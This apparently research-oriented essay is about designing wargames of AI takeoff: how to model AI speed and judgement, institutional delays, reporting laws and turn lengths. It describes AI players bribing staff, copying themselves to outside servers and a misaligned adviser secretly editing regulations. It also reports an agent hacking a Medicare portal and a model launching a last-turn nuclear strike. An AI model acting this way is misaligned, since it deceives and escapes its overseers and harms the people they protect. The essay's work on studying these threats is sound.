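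The reviewers found the model too rational to play the Kremlin convincingly. It never made a nuclear threat, and its government carried out every order without delays, corruption or confusion. A misaligned AI may have few of those human weaknesses, so this criticism matters less for that role. Unclear goals would matter more, because twelve years of thinking per round would be wasted on an AI with no goal to plan for. The model's actions were consistent from turn to turn, but the reviewers often couldn't tell what it was working towards, and it once proposed an environmental conference that served no clear Russian aim.

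It also made factual mistakes. It based a "safety zone" on a maritime convention that doesn't provide for one, and it offered Poland better terms on gas shipments that Russia doesn't make. The institute used what Wolfe calls ChatGPT 4.0, which was well behind the best models even then, so newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Wolfe's recommendations would help with any model. They include setting a clear objective at the start, showing it to the gamemaster, and having the model record which alternatives it rejected and why.

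Models may also differ from people in ways unrelated to speed. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) reported differences between the behaviour of simulated players and human experts in a US-China crisis game. If governments lose to a model in a takeoff exercise, the cause may be the model's speed or an unusual willingness to take risks. A control run with the same model and a delay before each reply would help separate the two.

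War on the Rocks argues that wargames essentially produce data about people, because players bring professional habits and beliefs that a survey might never uncover. That is a good reason to keep people playing ministers and chief executives. It is a weaker reason to have a person play the AI, because no player has professional experience of being one.

Using a model as an adviser is less risky than letting it play. The human player sets the goal and makes the decisions, while the model drafts ten plans in a few minutes, looks for flaws in them and predicts how each minister will respond. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that US intelligence officers have tried in open-ended games. Snow Globe can respond to any move and introduce unexpected events, and its developers saw it contribute usefully to human players' discussions. Their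 experience supports using models as advisers, but doesn't show how closely a person with such help can imitate a much faster AI.

The player still has to read what the model writes. Ten plans of 500 words take about twenty minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so asking for more plans soon stops helping. The designer also has to decide whether the government teams get a model. By the middle of a takeoff, ministers would probably have their own AI advisers, so denying these teams a model would give the AI side an advantage unrelated to its speed.

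### Better judgement and "undo" tokens

Better judgement is harder to represent, and this problem predates exercises about AI takeoff. According to Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* (2019), the US Army War College brought together two dozen officers and civilian experts to work on how to represent AI in wargames, which raised the question of how to simulate something smarter than the players.

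Kokotajlo's answer is a token that lets the AI players "undo" their last move. They earn one each time the AI improves itself, and they can use several together to return to a much earlier point. The token represents judgement, because a wiser system would have foreseen that the move would go badly and not made it.

Suppose the AI players try to bribe a technician, who reports them. They spend a token to undo the bribe, and now they know how it would turn out, which they couldn't have learned from any amount of discussion. A faster AI with the same judgement could have spent another month reading the technician's messages and still have misread him. Using a token also takes no thinking time, so a slow but very wise AI should have plenty of tokens, and a fast but ordinary one should have none.

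Even if judgement ultimately comes down to speed, that is no reason to expect a ten-minute pause to improve it. A person with pen and paper could, in principle, work through every step of any computation, including a superintelligence's, but this could take longer than the age of the universe.

The tokens have two drawbacks. First, they can cancel bad luck as well as bad judgement. If the technician reported the bribe only because the facilitator rolled a one, even a very wise player could not have predicted it. Second, in a game with human opponents, everyone has to forget what they just saw. The AI player can avoid the second problem by showing a move to the facilitator privately before committing to it. The facilitator answers "likely to work" or "likely to fail", based on what a very perceptive observer could know, and rolls the dice only if the player goes ahead.

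The facilitator can also supply the AI's foresight directly. In a role-playing scenario by Lars Kroll, four players take the roles of AIs with minds far superior to people's, and short scenes follow them through 200 years of history. The AIs can foresee catastrophes long before people can, and the players have to decide whether they may let these happen. This is a good way to explore what an AI should do with superior foresight, but it is less useful for finding out what an AI could achieve, because the forecasts come from the game master.

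A third approach is to find a better player. Kokotajlo also proposed a version of the computer strategy game *StarCraft* in which anyone who builds a supercomputer brings in a new player from a higher skill level, who may secretly be working against them. The original player can see that the new one is better but can't play that well themselves. The nearest equivalent in a tabletop exercise is to give the AI role to the best strategist available and the government roles to beginners. The difference in ability would be real, though much smaller than the one in the scenario. However, this casting would be a poor choice for an exercise meant to show how experienced officials respond.

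### Whether extra time can stand in for speed

The case for giving the AI side more table time depends partly on the assumption that the AI's advantage is thinking for longer. In *AI 2027*, this is only partly true by September, when a single copy running at human speed is already better at AI research than any person. Extra time could represent the AI's 50-fold speed advantage, but not its greater ability. The assumption fits better earlier in a takeoff, when systems are about as capable as good professionals but much faster.

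The player's plans also have to improve with the extra time. The first ten extra minutes probably help a great deal, because a hurried player forgets things, but the fifth hour may add almost nothing, when the player is tired. An AI with 50 days might keep improving its plan throughout by testing each step and revising the rest. To check how much a person gains, organisers could give several people the same briefing and 10, 20 or 40 minutes to write a plan, then ask judges who don't know the times to rank the results. If the 40-minute plans are no better than the 20-minute ones, the extra 20 minutes are wasted.

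A ten-minute pause gives the AI side no relative advantage if the governments also spend it reconsidering their position. Giving the AI side a separate room, homework, or time to work during the facilitator's calculations avoids this problem better than pausing with everyone at the table.

These conditions are easiest to meet in a real-time conversation, where a few minutes can match the AI's thinking time exactly. In a turn that covers several weeks, extra time makes the AI side a more careful opponent, but still a much weaker one than the AI in the story. A win for the governments therefore shows only that they can beat a well-prepared person. It is more worrying if they lose, unless the facilitator simply granted the AI powers such as irresistible persuasion.

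Even a perfect plan has to take effect in the world, and much of that takes a fixed amount of time.

### Waiting that thought can't shorten

Laboratory work, construction and other people's replies take about as long for a fast thinker as for a slow one. An exercise can show this by giving every action two numbers, one for thinking and one for waiting, and dividing only the first by the speed factor:

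scenario time needed = thinking time ÷ speed factor + waiting time

The figures here are illustrative:

| Action | Thinking | Waiting | Total for a person | Total at a speed factor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the weak points in a draft treaty | 10 days | None | 10 days | About 5 hours |
| Win over a minister by email | 5 days | 3 days for replies | 8 days | Just over 3 days |
| Develop a better coolant for chips | 60 days | 90 days of laboratory tests | 150 days | About 91 days |
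| Set up a robot factory | 200 days | 540 days of construction | 740 days | 544 days |

The AI finishes with the treaty 50 times sooner than a person would, but the factory only about 1.4 times sooner.

The facilitator can mark each action card with a letter: T for pure thought, R if it needs a reply and P if it needs physical work. A T action takes effect within the turn. For the others, the facilitator adds the waiting time to the date and puts the result on the list of upcoming events. Designing Kokotajlo's 3D-printed gun would be a T action, but printing and testing the parts would be a P action. These marks would also have slowed ChatGPT's Russia, which could have protested to the United Nations at once but would have had to wait for the coast guard vessels to arrive.

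Computer experiments need a waiting time too. In *AI 2027*, the company spends 25% of its computing power on experiments in June, and by September a shortage of computing power for experiments is the main limit on how much its enormous AI workforce can speed up research. An AI team that asks for a better training method should therefore have to wait for computers as well as spend resources on thinking.

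Waiting times can change during the story. If a minister who takes three days to answer an email hands the correspondence to an AI assistant that answers in seconds, the R action becomes almost a T action. An AI with enough money could hire five laboratories to run five tests at once instead of one after another, and better judgement might let it skip four of them. The facilitator should allow such savings when the player has the resources they require and can give a specific reason for them, beyond the AI being a superintelligence. Reporting deadlines and other official delays can go on the same cards.

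Early in a takeoff, these limits may not slow the AI down much. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out that research inside an AI company mostly avoids factory build times and regulations, so a takeoff could produce a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. *Superintelligence 5* notes that the outside world would seem very slow to a fast enough mind, and that such a mind might cope partly by living in a virtual world. An AI player who can see the waiting times will probably start with the treaty and the minister and leave the robot factory for later.

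## Keeping governments and companies at human speed

Governments and companies have delays of their own, which players easily forget. Three people playing the United States, China and a leading AI company can agree on a treaty in two minutes. A real treaty could take years, because it would need negotiators, lawyers, inspectors and a vote in the US Senate.

Compressed time causes two opposite errors, which can occur in the same turn. Institutions act too slowly when a president who could stop a training run with a phone call has to wait for the next turn, and too quickly when a decision takes effect as soon as a player announces it.

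Shorter turns reduce the first error but worsen the second. If a turn takes half an hour to play, two minutes of conversation correspond to six days of scenario time in a three-month turn and about six hours in a four-day turn.

Players also move fast because each represents many people. In the exercise Adler recounts in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, one man played the entire AI safety community, which in reality might argue for weeks about what it wanted. Sample actions in the Contrary Research exercise include proposing an AI testing treaty with China and spending $15 billion on chip factories with fast-tracked permits. A team can submit either in one line of text, and the AI model running the game determines how far the action progresses in six months.

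Leaving out the time governments need to act can decide who wins an exercise. In one variant of the AI Futures Project's exercise, a cautious and competent US government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the human side won easily. If the teams reached that agreement in one conversation and real governments would need eighteen months, the AI side may have lost mainly because the exercise left out the delay.

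### Where the time goes

An institution can lose time at five stages when it responds to an event. Someone has to notice the event and report it to whoever can act. That person or body has to decide what to do and get approval from others, such as a parliament, a court or an ally. Then officials have to carry out the decision.

A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 provides unusually exact dates for the early stages. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that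 the government released to parliament:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI notices the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| The agency's staff see the email | 10 to 11 September | about 36 hours |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
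| The prime minister's office hears of it | 15 to about 19 September | about 4 days |

Of these 92 days, 83 passed before the government heard anything. Prime minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). An exercise in which the warning came immediately and the cabinet responded slowly would have put nearly all of the delay in the wrong place.

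OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. It then wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. A facilitator would be unlikely to invent either detail, and both are easy to use in an exercise. If each turn covers a month and the breach happens in the first turn, the government's note stays in a sealed envelope until the fourth turn.

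This is a single case, and the damage was small. People would notice a blackout within seconds, so the delay before people notice an event should depend on how visible it is. The later stages are still under way in Australia, where the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### Deadlines and negotiations

Reporting deadlines are a reasonable starting point for pacing companies that obey the law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers of the most advanced models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

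California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days from discovery. According to the text at Counsel Stack, the law shortens this to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. At a speed factor of 50, an AI system gets 150 days of thinking time before the New York deadline and 750 days before California's ordinary deadline.

The difference between the two laws hardly affects play when turns last three months, because both reports can arrive before the next decision. With four-day turns, the New York report arrives by the next turn and the California report about four turns later.

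Neither law makes a company notice an incident sooner. If both deadlines had run from the discovery on 12 August in the Medicare case, the reports would have been due on 15 and 27 August. But neither law requires a report to Australia, and the breach may have been too minor to count. The catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

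A reporting deadline sets only the latest date for a report, so the person playing the company should be able to report on the first day, wait until the last, or stay silent and risk a penalty. The office that receives the report may have no power to stop anything, so the facilitator should add time for the report to reach the cabinet.

A routine report can be out of date before the next one arrives. New York requires large developers to report to the state every three months, summarizing any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. In *AI 2027*, AI research becomes five times faster between June and September, so by late August the June summary would probably describe systems the company had already replaced.

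Approval from other countries may have no deadline at all. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years when a round of talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia had blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The UN talks are a better guide to agreements that need nearly every country's consent than to a treaty between the United States and China, which could be much quicker because fewer governments could block it.

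### Rules that create delay

The simplest rule is to give each action a lead time. Perla and Markowitz suggest a look-up table for decisions such as sending an aircraft carrier group from its home port. When the leaders give the order, the table shows the date when a commander can use the ships. A takeoff exercise could have a similar table for inspections, export controls and emergency laws.

It helps to divide the lead time into stages. Suppose a data centre inspection takes two days to decide on, ten days for a court to approve and eight days to organise. The company can fight the inspection in court or move its servers in the meantime, and the government can see which stage is delaying the inspection.

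Limits on the number of actions, like those in Intelligence Rising, represent scarce attention. They control how many things a government can do but not how long each one takes. A team with one action left can still use it to conclude a treaty instantly, so the limit works best when actions also have lead times.

Another rule requires consent from people who have reasons to refuse. The president's treaty might need approval from someone playing the Senate, and a company's promise to pause might need it from someone playing the board. Consent becomes harder to get as the number of parties grows. If each of 128 countries had a 99% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of all of them agreeing would be only about 28%. In a friendly group, however, players may agree within a minute. The facilitator can slow them down by allowing one exchange of drafts per two weeks of scenario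 time.

Some decisions become public long before they take effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) compared the two laws' reporting deadlines in January 2026, almost a year before the New York law takes effect. A nine-month takeoff would fit into that gap. In an exercise, opponents can use this time to prepare. If the United States announces a ban on chip exports 60 days ahead, China can spend those days stockpiling chips, and an AI system with a speed factor of 50 has the equivalent of about eight years to think of ways around the ban.

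The facilitator can also deliver messages late. *OPERATION MARKET GARDEN* describes a large game about the 1944 Allied airborne attack in the Netherlands, which represented surprise by letting only the Allies write orders on the first turn. In a takeoff exercise, a government that lost a turn would know that something had happened, so it is better to let it write orders as usual, unaware that an AI system has escaped, and find out later that it has spent a month negotiating over the wrong problem.

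### When turns get shorter

All of these rules change their meaning if the designer writes them in turns. Suppose turns shrink from three months to four days:

| Rule written in turns | With three-month turns | With four-day turns | Rule written in scenario time |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order takes effect one turn later | 3 months' delay | 4 days' delay | It takes effect after 90 days |
| Each team gets two actions per turn | 8 actions a year | about 180 actions a year | Each team gets 8 actions a year and can save them |
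| Countries can sign a treaty in the turn they propose it | up to 3 months of talks | up to 4 days of talks | Nobody can sign until 60 days after the first draft |
| A ban starts one turn after its announcement | 3 months to prepare | 4 days to prepare | It starts on a stated date |
| The government learns of a theft one turn late | 3 months' ignorance | 4 days' ignorance | The facilitator holds the message for 83 days |

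Under the rules in the last column, a 90-day delay is one turn early in the exercise and more than 22 turns at the height of the takeoff. A player who orders something late may never see it take effect. When players place an order, the facilitator should tell them when it is expected to take effect, so they can decide whether it is still worth doing.

Hobby designers have used action limits to address the same problem. In *time frame*, a forum discussion of a Second World War computer game, one participant warned that moving to 26 simultaneous turns a year would almost double the game's activity, so the designers would have to scale down production and action points to match.

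Scaling down the number of allowed actions for shorter turns can leave a government unable to respond to a crisis, even if teams can save actions. Eight actions a year is about one for every eleven four-day turns, so teams need a way to get extra actions in exchange for something else.

Delays much shorter than a turn need no rule. A participant in *Telescoping Time Scales*, a forum discussion of games like *Civilization*, pointed out that a jet could circle the globe hundreds of times in a one-year turn. Similarly, a facilitator can ignore an hour-long phone call between two presidents when a turn covers three months, but not when it covers six hours.

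### A slow track and a fast track

No single turn length suits both a cabinet that meets every two weeks and a security team that reacts within hours. But in many of the Naval War College's Global War Games, which Perla and Markowitz describe, national leaders and commanders in battle shared one clock.

While the leaders sat through briefings about where to send aircraft carriers, play at the lower levels could become very slow. Once the fighting began, the leaders had to wait while the umpires worked through it.

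Running separate games avoids the waiting. Before a 1995 game about a humanitarian emergency, the designers worked out how several broad responses might turn out. When the players made their first decision, the designers took the prepared outcome that fit best, adjusted it, and moved the clock forward by several months. Similarly, a few experts could play out a takeoff inside an AI company on Monday, and government players could deal with the results on Friday. However, the government players would not be able to change what happened on Monday, and the experts would have to guess the government's decisions.

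If the government has to be able to intervene, the two levels can run at the same time:

| | Slow track | Fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Cabinet, leaders of Congress, foreign governments | AI systems, company security team, government duty officer |
| Scenario time per turn | 12 days | 3 days |
| Table time per turn | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Turns in a four-hour session | 6 | 24 |

Four fast turns take as long as one slow turn on both clocks, so the tracks stay synchronized. They meet at the end of each slow turn, when a report is due, and when something happens that everyone would notice, such as a blackout.

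Suppose an AI agent copies itself to an outside server on day 2, and the company notices on day 5. Under New York's deadline, the report is due on day 8, so the facilitator brings the cabinet a note about 27 minutes into its first discussion. Under California's ordinary deadline, the report isn't due until day 20, when the cabinet is in its second turn and the fast players are in their seventh.

Someone has to keep the events in order. Perla and Markowitz give the example of a game with five-minute tactical turns and one-hour operational turns. An air strike that takes 50 minutes to reach its target has to arrive after ten tactical turns and at the right point in the operational turn. They describe software for this, but in an exercise with a dozen players, one facilitator per track and a shared list of dated events should be enough.

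Orders need dates as well. In the Global War Games, a regional commander might plan an attack with two carrier groups while the national leaders were sending one of them elsewhere. If the commander heard too late, the umpires had to surprise him with the loss or throw out the plan. In a takeoff exercise, a company may start a training run on day 9 in a data centre that the government seized on day 8. If the notice arrives on day 10, the facilitator can use the dates to work out that the company loses a day's work, and doesn't need to replay the turn.

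One track will sometimes finish early and have to wait. The umpires can freeze the upper level until the lower one catches up, which Perla and Markowitz call a stop-action game, but this wastes senior players' time. Perla and Markowitz recommend letting the level that needs the most time set the pace of each turn.

That advice is risky for a takeoff exercise because it can give the government time it would not have. If the scenario clock stops and the AI player sits idle for 15 minutes while ministers argue, their indecision has no consequences for them. The cabinet's turn should therefore end after 40 minutes whether or not it has decided, with its earlier orders still in force.

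When a game jumps forward in time, earlier orders can become absurd. An American general told Perla and Markowitz about a game in which his team ordered aircraft to keep attacking the enemy in certain locations. Overnight, the umpires moved the game forward by several weeks. The enemy changed direction, but the aircraft kept bombing the empty positions.

The duty officer on the fast track helps prevent this. That player can isolate a server or wake a minister, within limits set by the cabinet. Parts of real governments also work fast. Once Services Australia's staff had seen OpenAI's email, analysts in the agency's round-the-clock security centre investigated overnight.

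Players who are waiting will want to watch the other track. Perla and Markowitz heard of naval commanders who learned a lot by watching their subordinates play, but they warn that watching distorts the flow of information. Ministers who watched the fast track would know about the copied agent six days before the report was due, so the tracks need separate rooms.

A small group with one facilitator can play the tracks one after the other. Russell, writing about a series of medieval battle games, explains that events on different turns may happen at the same time, much as a film cuts between scenes. The group could play the company's 12 days first and then the same 12 days for the cabinet. The two accounts won't contradict each other if every cabinet order takes at least 12 days to have an effect. Any action with a faster effect has to go through the duty officer.

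### Paying for speed

Long delays may understate how fast institutions can act in an emergency. SB 53 shortens its incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours when lives are at risk. In RAND's simulated meetings, senior officials settle on advice to the president in one sitting. Girven also lists the ability to act on compressed timescales among the needs identified in the Two Moonshots exercises.

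AI advisers could also save time, though mostly on reading and drafting. Suppose a regulation takes 30 days to write and 30 days to get through consultation and approval. An adviser that makes the writing ten times faster cuts the total from 60 days to 33. The total could fall further if the people giving approval also relied on AI.

Fixed delays would rule all of this out. But governments take some of their time to check facts, hear objections and find mistakes, so a good rule lets players gain speed by accepting weaker checks. The Forge, an Australian military website, describes a game about the 1943 battle of Kursk in which players have to buy movement and combat by giving up replacement troops. A takeoff exercise could offer the government a similar choice when it orders an inspection. These figures are illustrative:

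| Procedure | Time until inspectors arrive | Chance of a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 40 days | 5% |
| Shortened review | 10 days | 20% |
| Overnight order | 1 day | 40% |

A serious mistake might mean raiding the wrong data centre or shutting down computers that a hospital depends on. The facilitator rolls in secret and reveals a mistake only when someone could plausibly have discovered it. A single overnight order may well be worth the risk, but if the government shortens five reviews, the chance of at least one serious mistake rises from 23% to 67%.

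The downside of using AI advisers can depend on the AI's goals. The government gets its regulation in 33 days, but if the adviser is misaligned, the AI player may secretly change one detail, such as exempting a particular data centre. The government finds the change only if it uses some of the time it saved to have people check the text.

Players should not be able to shorten every delay. An emergency order in Washington can't supply another government's consent, and a chip factory takes years to build. A government also can't speed up its response before it knows there is an emergency. If Australian officials had acted instantly on OpenAI's email, the prime minister's office would have heard nine days sooner about a breach that was already 83 days old. To gain more time than that, players would have to use actions earlier in the exercise to improve monitoring of AI agents or tighten reporting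 rules.

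## How hurried play affects what an exercise can show

In one online game of Intelligence Rising, the United States and China spent about six years of scenario time building an agreement to stop most work on more capable AI. The agreement collapsed within ten minutes of play. China was close to winning through cyber power, so the US team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons. Alphabet pursued human-level AI instead. The US team had already used both of its actions for the turn, and one of its two players later described tearing their hair out for two minutes. The idea of sending the military into Alphabet came too late. China attacked the company's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

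The player concluded that the fate of the world might depend on two such minutes. But each turn represented two years, so at half an hour per turn, two minutes correspond to about seven weeks and ten minutes to eight months. A real president would have had time to call in the company's directors, send inspectors and ask Congress for new powers.

To separate the effects of the simulated world from those of the time limit, we can ask whether an event would still have happened if the players had had as long as the people they represented. The US team would probably still have had a motive for cheating, because more time would not have removed China's lead in cyber power. The rules also contributed to that motive, since they let one team win or everyone lose, but not everyone win. Another event in the same game clearly depended on the time limit. While the teams were rushing to finish a treaty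 before the end of a round, China's player omitted a no-hacking promise from the second draft, and the US player signed without noticing. Government lawyers with weeks to compare the drafts would almost certainly have caught the omission.

### Are the governments slow, or the rules?

The same test applies to a much broader result. After 43 games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that government policy is reactive and slow. Government players usually dealt with problems that AI had already caused, and companies advanced faster than governments could plan.

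Much of the slowness comes from the rules. A government gets two policy actions per turn, or ten in ten years. Companies have the same limit, but their research doesn't use actions. New AI capabilities also bring "concerns", the game's term for harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. Suppose companies create three concerns a turn and each government action fixes one. If the US team spends one action on each of two elections, it can fix at most eight of the fifteen concerns that arise in ten years, however good its players are. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

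The rules don't explain how governments used their actions. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were already automating jobs on a large scale or trying to build radically transformative AI. In other games, a government took strong action on safety early on and then moved to other goals. Chinese teams had the same two actions as American teams but were generally more consistent. Real governments can also be slow to act without a half-hour timer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that social media went unregulated for over a decade.

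Haste may still have limited the players' ideas. The facilitators thought that government teams struggled to invent effective policies, but they also noticed that players were more creative in person than online, so the format affects how inventive a government appears. The groups came mostly from courses, student societies, think tanks and companies. Officials with years of experience in technology policy might have had better ideas and thought of them faster.

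The 43 games are weak evidence that governments are slow, because the designers largely decided in advance how slow they would be. They are better evidence that governments react to problems instead of preventing them. Organisers could check this by giving government teams four actions a turn in half of the games. If the teams used the extra actions on problems that had already occurred, a shortage of actions would probably not explain their failure to prevent problems.

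### Experiments on haste

Hurry can also make people more aggressive. In *Is hostile behavior intuitive or deliberative?* (Bilancini, Boncinelli and colleagues, 2026), 1,120 adults in the UK played a short game for small sums of money. Each player chose a hostile or a peaceful option. A hostile player took the whole prize from a peaceful one, but two hostile players both lost money.

| Time to decide | Share choosing the hostile option |
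|---|---|
| At most 10 seconds | 40% |
| No limit | 31% |
| At least 60 seconds | 24% |
| At least 60 seconds, with written reasons | 22% |

The difference between a plain one-minute wait and no limit could be due to chance. The effect of the ten-second limit came mainly from people who overran it. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that these people felt the pressure most, which is plausible. If so, a time limit may hardly affect players who are comfortable deciding fast.

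The researchers also varied how much two hostile players would lose in a fight. In the two groups that had to wait, taken together, people were less hostile when they stood to lose more. The other two groups combined showed no such pattern, although a direct comparison of the treatments did not confirm the difference. If the difference is real, a designer who raises the stakes of a war over Taiwan and sees no change in hurried players' behaviour may have learned only that they had no time to think about the stakes.

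Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025), in *Shooting From the Hip*, found a similar effect in foreign policy. In their survey experiment, American adults forced to decide quickly chose more forceful responses, and those made to think carefully became more diplomatic. They also found that, in US government documents from the Cold War, words about deterrence were more closely associated with words about intuition than with words about deliberation. That suggests officials may share the tendency, but it doesn't show that officials escalate when hurried.

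Hurry can also prevent agreement. In an experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey, pairs of students negotiated over a salary budget, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The failure rate was 4.5% when pairs had ten minutes, 31% when they had 90 seconds, and 38% when they had 45 seconds. Even the most hurried pairs had time for several offers, so typing speed wasn't the problem. Time pressure mattered more when the students' opening demands were far apart, as those of the United States and China usually are. Earlier research on negotiation is more mixed, and many studies found that people concede more under time pressure.

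All of these limits are far shorter than a half-hour turn, so for most of a turn, players are probably more like the students with ten minutes than those with 45 seconds. The danger is greatest just before teams have to commit, which is when the US player signed the faulty draft. A facilitator can easily reduce it by refusing new treaty texts in the last five minutes of a turn, or by adding five minutes for everyone to read what they are about to sign.

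Sometimes the time pressure is part of the scenario. Researchers at Princeton University built a virtual-reality simulation, *The Nuclear Biscuit*, in which the participant is a US president with about 15 minutes to respond to an incoming nuclear strike. The participants were students and policy professionals from Washington, and the results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would calmly weigh the options. Here 15 minutes of play represent 15 minutes in the scenario, so a hasty decision is evidence about the situation. In a two-year turn, 15 minutes of play represent a year, so the exercise's timetable is the more likely cause of a president's hasty decision.

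### Knowing that the end is near

Players may also take risks on the last turn that they would have avoided earlier, such as breaking a treaty, because the exercise ends before any consequences follow.

Suppose a team that breaks a treaty gains three points at once, then loses one point to sanctions on every remaining turn. Breaking the treaty with five turns left would leave the team two points worse off, but breaking it with two turns left would leave it one point better off. The other teams can make the same calculation, so they may stop trusting the treaty before anyone has broken it.

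The nuclear crisis games in *AI Arms and Influence* show how large the effect may be, at least among language models. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play 21 games, nine open-ended and twelve with a stated deadline. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four open-ended games and won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of those six, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the final turn. Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline. However, Payne notes that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so the scenarios themselves may account for some of the difference.

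People do something similar in Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the United States and China often began negotiating near the end of a game, usually failed to find terms acceptable to both, and often broke the agreements they did reach. Cyberattacks or military conflict could follow in the closing minutes. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop its rival from finishing first.

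Some of this desperation may be realistic, since a government that expects its rival to gain overwhelming power next month may also feel that it has nothing left to lose. To test this, the facilitator can announce at the start that play will continue for two more turns after the first radically transformative system arrives. If the losing side still attacks, it is probably afraid of its rival, but if the attacks mostly stop, the players had been reacting to the end of the session.

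Another remedy is to hide the ending. Suppose the facilitator rolls a die after each turn and ends the game on certain numbers. If the chance of ending is *q* each time, then

expected number of further turns = (1 − *q*) ÷ *q*

If each turn has a one-in-six chance of being the last, players can always expect five more turns, so a player who breaks the treaty loses an average of five points to gain three. If the chance is one in three, they can expect only two more turns, and cheating is worthwhile from the start. A hidden ending therefore deters cheating only if players expect enough turns to remain.

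A die is also awkward for an exercise that has to fit into an afternoon. If each turn has a one in six chance of being the last, there is a 17% chance that the game ends after one turn and a 23% chance that it is still running after eight. It is easier to allow time for nine turns, draw the actual number from six to nine beforehand and seal it in an envelope. Players will become more suspicious from the sixth turn onwards, but they can't know which turn is the last, and save a surprise for it, unless the game reaches the ninth.

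### Long and short sessions

Organizers can shorten a session by giving players less time per turn or fewer turns, and the effects may differ. *The Endgame*, Phoenix's 40-player game, has three rounds. A participant who appears to be describing this game said it lasted an hour and a half. That would give players about half an hour per round, the same as in the AI Futures Project exercise, but fewer chances to respond to what the others did.

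In one playtest, the three people playing "The Public" did little for two rounds except complain and worry. In the third, they attempted something like a coup against the US government, and the game ended before anyone learned whether it had worked. A fourth round would have given the government a chance to respond. It might also have made the Public more cautious, since they would have had to face the consequences if the coup failed.

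With 40 players, the facilitator is in more of a hurry than anyone else. If the players form about 13 teams of three and the facilitator has 15 minutes per round to work out results, the facilitator can spend just over a minute on each team.

The same participant found the shorter game about as instructive as more than six hours of the AI Futures Project exercise. If that were generally true, organisers could run four short sessions in the time one long session takes and reach far more people.

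This is one person's tentative impression of two games that differed in much more than length. The participant also had less left to learn from whichever game came second. Players can also learn a great deal that is false. Someone might remember for years that treaties collapse in ten minutes, when the game's timetable had caused the collapse. To compare formats properly, organisers would have to assign people to them at random and ask everyone the same questions before the game and a month afterwards.

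### Changing only the turn length

Researchers have already run wargames as experiments. An article in War on the Rocks describes near-identical crisis games run at the same time. In some games, players learned that an opponent had shot down a drone, and in others, that it had shot down a piloted aircraft. Using drones could lead to less escalation. The same method would work for testing turn length, with the same briefing, roles and rules in every game.

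It is harder to change only one thing, though, because shorter turns mean either more turns or a shorter story. Three versions of a nine-month takeoff would separate the effects:

| Version | Turns | Scenario time per turn | Table time per turn | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 month | 30 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| B | 3 | 3 months | 90 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| C | 3 | 3 months | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |

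A and B have the same compression ratio, so a difference in their outcomes would come from how often players can decide. If governments agree on a pause in A but not in B, they need more chances to respond. B and C have the same turns, so a difference in their outcomes would come from players having less time to think in C. If governments agree on a pause in B but not in C, they need more time to talk.

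Delays and action limits have to be set in scenario time, or the teams in A would get three times as many actions as the others. The organisers should also decide beforehand which outcomes to record, such as whether the United States and China have a working agreement at the end of the nine months.

This would take a lot of people. The players in a game influence one another, so a game with a dozen players provides one result, not twelve. If the governments failed to agree in 30% of the unhurried games and 60% of the hurried ones, researchers would need about 42 games of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Comparing just two of the versions would therefore take 84 games and about 1,000 players. That is roughly twice as many games as Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on from almost four years. For comparison, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*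 (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used 580 players to study how new technologies affect nuclear stability. If the real difference were as small as the one in Bilancini and colleagues' experiment (31% versus 40%), researchers would need more than 400 games of each kind.

### Language models as test players

Language models make it practical to run this many games. League and Dawson (2026) estimate in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that researchers can run hundreds of games with model players in hours, while with people they would run dozens over several months.

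The basic tools have existed since 2024, when *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* introduced Snow Globe. One model plays each leader, and another combines their plans into a story of what happens "in the next month". A researcher can change the turn length just by changing that phrase. The developers simulated a dispute between two fictional countries over a province. Each game was a single turn covering a year, and they ran 20 games for each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one game when both leaders wanted peace above all, in four when one was a hawk, and in 14 when both were. The developers warn against trusting the exact frequencies, but it makes sense that conflict was more common with more hawkish leaders.

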